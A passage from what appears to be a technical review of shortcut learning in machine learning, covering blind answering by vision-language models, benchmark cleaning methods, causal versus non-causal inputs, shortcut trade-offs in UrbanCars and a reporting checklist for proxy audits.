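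A model may even need skill to answer correctly without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave newer models only the answer options, and GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a school science test. In their written reasoning, models sometimes guessed what the question was. When they did this on ARC, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones. Some of these guesses may be memories of a public benchmark, and written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Still, the options alone can be enough for the score because a capable model can reconstruct the question from them.

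*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that locate mistakes in the records of AI agents. It tests directly whether a model relies on a cue by moving the cue within a record and leaving the mistake in place. It also tracks accuracy, because a model can depend on a cue without giving the answer the cue suggests.

### Answering without an image

Asadi and colleagues found that vision-language models keep much of their accuracy when the images are missing, and often describe the absent images. This doesn't show that the models ignore images that are present, but Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* why training might allow that. The difference in loss between the best model that ignores images and the best model overall is only the information about the answer that the image adds to the question. This is the ideal retraining cost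 with the image as the removed input. If the question nearly determines the answer, the difference is tiny, and we can't tell from the training loss whether a model uses the image. Ordinary training data also include no examples with missing images, so the loss doesn't directly constrain what a model does without one.

A model may also invent an image when none is there and still use real ones. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. On MMStar, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the proper images changed by no more than one point. If answering without images were a sign that a model doesn't use them, removing the habit should have affected accuracy more. The training also led one of the models to wrongly decline to answer for between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, depending on the training run.

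*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that models answer without an image in two ways. In what the paper calls textual bias, the model works out or guesses the answer from the words. In what it calls a spurious image, the model forms an internal representation of something it hasn't been shown and answers as if it had seen it. Rewriting questions to remove verbal clues would help only with textual bias.

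They looked for evidence inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL:

1. They asked each question in five wordings, with and without the image.
2. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage-like" if it said without the image that it couldn't answer.
3. They looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like response and another didn't, which keeps the image and the subject the same.
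4. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of response apart from the model's activations while the image was present.

As a control, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses. They also measured how much the question raises the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" Each pair of figures in the table lists Ovis first and Qwen second, and the last column is for Ovis.

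| Benchmark | Probe accuracy (%) | Word classifier (%) | Mirage-like cases where the question seems to need the image (%) | Gain from the question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0 / 72.0 | 61.9 / 59.1 | 98 | −0.41 |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0 / 57.8 | 57.7 / 54.8 | 58 | 1.20 |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0 / 57.2 | 66.7 / 45.5 | 50 | 0.30 |

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that VQA-RAD produces mostly spurious images, because its questions offer little help, and that the other two benchmarks produce a mixture, which is harder for a single probe to recognise. If so, separating the questions that need an image from those that don't should make the probes more accurate. They tried this on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. Their explanation is that a model may not need an image for the same questions a person does. The benchmarks may instead differ in some simpler way.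 For example, VQA-RAD has many yes-no questions, where two responses can easily agree by chance.

A deeper problem is that a model is labelled mirage-like even when it reads an X-ray correctly, if it would have guessed the same diagnosis without the image. The label shows that the text was enough for the answer, but the paper's argument is about what the model relied on when it had the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that they use the label as a stand-in, and present the two behaviours as a hypothesis that needs testing by intervention. For instance, an experimenter could suppress the supposed spurious image inside the model and check whether the answer changes.

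### What each pattern of results supports

| Pattern of results | What it supports | What else could explain it or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy-only model scores about as well as the full model | The score doesn't require the intended evidence | The full model may use that evidence anyway, or the proxy-only model may be reconstructing what is missing |
| A proxy-only model scores close to chance | This learner found no usable pattern in this input | The learner was too weak, or the shortcut needs two inputs together |
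| Retraining without the proxy hardly lowers the score | A model of this kind can do without it | A second proxy took over, and the original model may still depend on the first |
| Retraining without the proxy lowers the score a lot | The proxy adds information that the new model couldn't get elsewhere | The new model was badly tuned, or the intended evidence is too weak for the task |
| Changing the proxy in the trained model has little effect | This model is insensitive to this particular change | Other inputs carry the same information, or an average hides a few large effects |
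| Changing the proxy in the trained model has a large effect | This model's output depends on that input | The edit produced an input unlike anything in training |
| Retraining costs little, but changing the proxy in the trained model costs a lot | The model relies on a proxy that a new model could replace | The edit exaggerated the reliance by creating impossible combinations |
| The model follows the intended evidence when the proxy disagrees | It can use that evidence and did so in these cases | The edit added another clue, or the proxy still decides harder cases |
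| The model gives the same answer with and without the image | The text is enough for that answer | The model read the image and reached the same answer, or the two agreed by chance |
| The model predicts people's choices well without an input | The remaining data carry information about the choices | The input caused the choices, and the record of past choices reflects it |

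## Whether to drop the proxy, keep it or change the benchmark

When an audit finds that a score rests on a proxy, the people responsible for the model or benchmark must drop the proxy if it won't exist at prediction time, like call duration in the bank data. For other proxies, the right choice depends on what they want to claim, and they can combine several remedies.

| Choice | When it fits | Example |
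|---|---|---|
| Keep the proxy and narrow the claim | The input is available and legitimate in use, and good predictions are all that users need | A car's speed in a driving planner |
| Drop the proxy from the model | The input comes too late, or the model fails when proxy and target disagree | Call duration in the bank data |
| Remove or rewrite test items | The shortcut affects some items, and enough sound ones remain | Counting questions whose answer is usually 2 |
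| Collect data in which the proxy no longer predicts the target | The shortcut runs through nearly all the data | Robot tasks that share one scene, so that only the instruction identifies the task |
| Report scores with and without the proxy | Readers will use the same benchmark for different claims | Planners with and without ego status |

Keeping the proxy doesn't reduce accuracy, but it limits what the developer can claim, as with sepsis alerts that follow doctors' suspicions. Dropping it helps only if the other inputs provide enough information, as the robot arms' wide-angle wrist cameras did.

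### The case for keeping proxies

The best argument for keeping proxies comes from tests of models in new settings. A common view in machine learning is that causes keep their effects when circumstances change, while other associations may break, so a model that uses only causes should transfer better. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 tasks with tabular data about health, work, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on some groups or places and tested them on others. In one task, for example, they tested models that predicted income on data from New England.

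Each task had two selections of inputs. The narrow one contained only inputs that almost certainly influence the target and are hardly influenced by it. The wider one added inputs whose influence is uncertain or runs both ways. On all 16 tasks, models with every available input had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original setting and the new one. Judging by the plots, the gap was at most about one percentage point for diabetes and unemployment. It was far larger for income, where accuracy in New England ranged from about 60% to 80% across the sets of inputs and a constant guess.

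The narrow selection was a weak comparison because it had so few inputs, with 4 of 23 for income (age, sex, race and place of birth) and 5 of 7,491 for two of the hospital tasks. On 7 of the 16 tasks, models with this selection did little more than predict the most common label. The wider selection is a fairer comparison, although for some tasks it was almost the full set, such as 39 of 40 inputs for sepsis. On 15 tasks, models with the wider selection and models with the full set lost statistically indistinguishable amounts of accuracy in the new setting. The study is therefore good evidence that non-causal inputs did no harm in these data, but weaker evidence that they helped much.

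Removing an input clearly improved accuracy in the new setting on only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. That input was the skill the question tested, which is obviously a cause.

This result doesn't cover every reason for dropping a proxy. One input in the unemployment task is whether the person worked last week. A "yes" nearly rules out unemployment in any group of people, so the input should transfer well. But as with creatinine in the kidney data, good transfer isn't evidence that the model has the claimed ability, and a leaked column could transfer well too.

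Nastl and Hardt limit their conclusion to typical tabular data and point to promising results for causal methods on images. In their simulations, causal inputs alone did best only when a large change affected nothing but the consequences of the target. They also describe a case where causal reasoning may be needed. Researchers used records from 78 hospitals to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records could recommend treating asthma patients at home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

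Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain the result by causes that nobody recorded. Suppose a hidden cause *u* influences both the input *x* and the target *y*. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

Even if P(*y* | *x*, *u*) is the same everywhere, P(*y* | *x*) changes when *u* is more common in one place than in another. A model that uses only *x* will transfer badly, even though *x* is a genuine cause. Adding an input that tracks *u* can help, whether or not that input is a cause. In a simulated example, a regression on *x* alone got the direction of its effect wrong, and adding such an input improved predictions in new settings. In hospital data, a doctor's order for a test may help in the same way if it reflects how ill the patient looked and no other column records that.

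Other evidence is mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on patients aged up to 75 and tested them on older ones, and the version with non-causal inputs did better than the version without them. *CAFE* (2026) tested a program that builds new inputs by combining existing columns according to how well they correlate with the target. In two of three tests on data from another state or a later year, predictions were worse with these inputs than with the original columns. Both findings are compatible with those of Nastl and Hardt, who kept or dropped existing columns and didn't build new ones.

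### What removing test questions has achieved

If the claim is about an ability, changing the model's inputs may not be enough, and the benchmark may need repair. Brown and colleagues repaired VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from videos, with hand-written filters for each type of question. The filters used only statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%).

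For the video model that Brown and colleagues had fine-tuned on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. To check whether this was only an effect of using fewer questions, they also removed 54% at random, and the average gap stayed at 12.4 points. But the repair was incomplete, because fine-tuning still raised the score without video by 11.7 points on the repaired benchmark, compared with 18.8 on the original.

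The gap widened substantially only for the two models with the highest blind scores. The filters also changed what the benchmark tests, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore offer the filtered benchmark as a separate test rather than a replacement.

They also tried an automatic procedure that removes the questions a blind model finds easiest, retrains that model and repeats. It has to repeat because each removal changes which remaining answers are predictable. At the same removal rate and within each question type, the procedure widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, less than the hand-written filters did.

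On MMMU, the college-level exam benchmark, pruning did no better than removing questions at random. When Brown and colleagues pruned 100 questions, one model's gap moved from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. They expected this, because a blind model had learned almost nothing from MMMU's questions. But the first model's gap also barely changed on the repaired VSI-Bench, so it may be a poor way to detect successful repairs.

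Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter procedure called B-Clean. They ask every model in a comparison all the questions with the images withheld, remove each question that at least one model answers correctly, and compare the models on the rest. The table gives the percentage correct with images, before and after this cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
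|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

B-Clean removed between 74% and 77% of the questions, but random guessing alone would have removed many of them. By the formula for lucky guesses, three models guessing independently would produce at least one correct answer on 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions. Most of the discarded questions may therefore have been sound.

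Rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place and Gemini-3-Pro stayed first. The two models had been almost level on MedXpertQA-MM, but GPT-5.1 had led by 8 points on MMMU-Pro. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro it trails by 1.1 points, or about five questions. The two models are therefore close on that test, and the gap is too small to show that Gemini-2.5-Pro is better.

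The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret on their own. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. This can happen because B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that gives the same answer with the image always fails. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't included in the cleaning. Adding a fourth model would change which questions the other three are tested on.

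Brown and colleagues suggest repairing a benchmark by deleting questions, rewriting them or varying the answers. Dishwashers, for example, are nearly all the same size, so a designer could leave out questions about their size or look for dishwashers of more unusual sizes. Asadi and colleagues favour private or regularly updated tests, because questions from public tests end up in training data.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

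A model trained to avoid one shortcut may switch to another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture contains two other cues, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, each cue matches the type of car 95% of the time.

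The table shows accuracy on pictures with the usual mix of cues and how many points accuracy drops when a cue doesn't match. Group DRO is a training method that gives more weight to whichever group of pictures has the highest error. It needs labels for the cue the model should ignore.

| Training | Usual accuracy (%) | Drop, wrong background | Drop, wrong object | Drop, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
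| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With only one cue labelled, the model relied less on that cue and more than twice as much on the other. An auditor who tested only the labelled cue would have concluded that the repair had worked. The partial repair did have some benefit, because the model did better than before when both cues were wrong.

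Li and colleagues found a real example in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Overlaying a similar watermark on all the test photographs cut one standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training with artificial watermarks largely removed this weakness and raised reliance on backgrounds only from 5.19 to 5.34 points. The increase was much smaller than in UrbanCars, where the researchers had made both cues equally strong.

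The Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, such as one with a swapped background. Another layer predicts which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the others accordingly. This worked well on both datasets, but creating the altered pictures requires knowing the shortcuts in advance.

### Benchmarks for shortcuts disagree

Developers looking for a training method that resists shortcuts usually consult benchmarks that compare such methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that these benchmarks often give conflicting results. In published results, the best method on Waterbirds, where the background suggests the kind of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Both benchmarks rank each method by its accuracy on the group of images where it does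 worst.

Bell and colleagues argue that a useful benchmark has to meet three conditions. Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree most with those that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they compare an ordinary model with one trained to give small groups more weight:

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)]

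A high *K* means the shortcut is a major reason the task is difficult. Of the benchmarks examined, ImageNetBG met none of the three conditions, and MultiNLI, which was built for another purpose, failed the third.

They advise developers to calculate *K* for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. In a trial on eight datasets, this strategy was the best or joint best of three on five. On average, it beat the usual practice of picking the method with the best overall average by only about a third of a point. On MetaShift, it did 7.7 points worse than picking the method with the best average on valid benchmarks. A developer with the resources should therefore test several methods on cases from the application where the shortcut fails.

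### A short reporting list

In *REFORMS*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) offer a 32-item checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on it. For one item, authors have to explain why every input is legitimate. As a warning, Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included blood pressure drug use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* suggests that leakage is so common partly because earlier checklists didn't address it.

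REFORMS also asks for appropriate baselines, but no item specifically requires a proxy-only score or an ablation. A report on a possible shortcut needs both:

1. State the claim in one sentence, including whom or what it covers, when the model makes its prediction and which evidence it is supposed to use. As REFORMS also asks, name the settings in which the result may not hold.
2. List the inputs according to how each one predicts the target, with the time at which each becomes available. If someone calculated the label, give the rule.
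3. Give the score of the suspected proxy alone, next to chance and the full model's score. Name the inputs and the learner used for this baseline.
4. Give the results of both kinds of ablation, for single proxies and for groups, with the spread between training runs.
5. Report the cases where proxy and target disagree separately from the overall score, with their number and how often the model followed each. If there are no such cases, say so.
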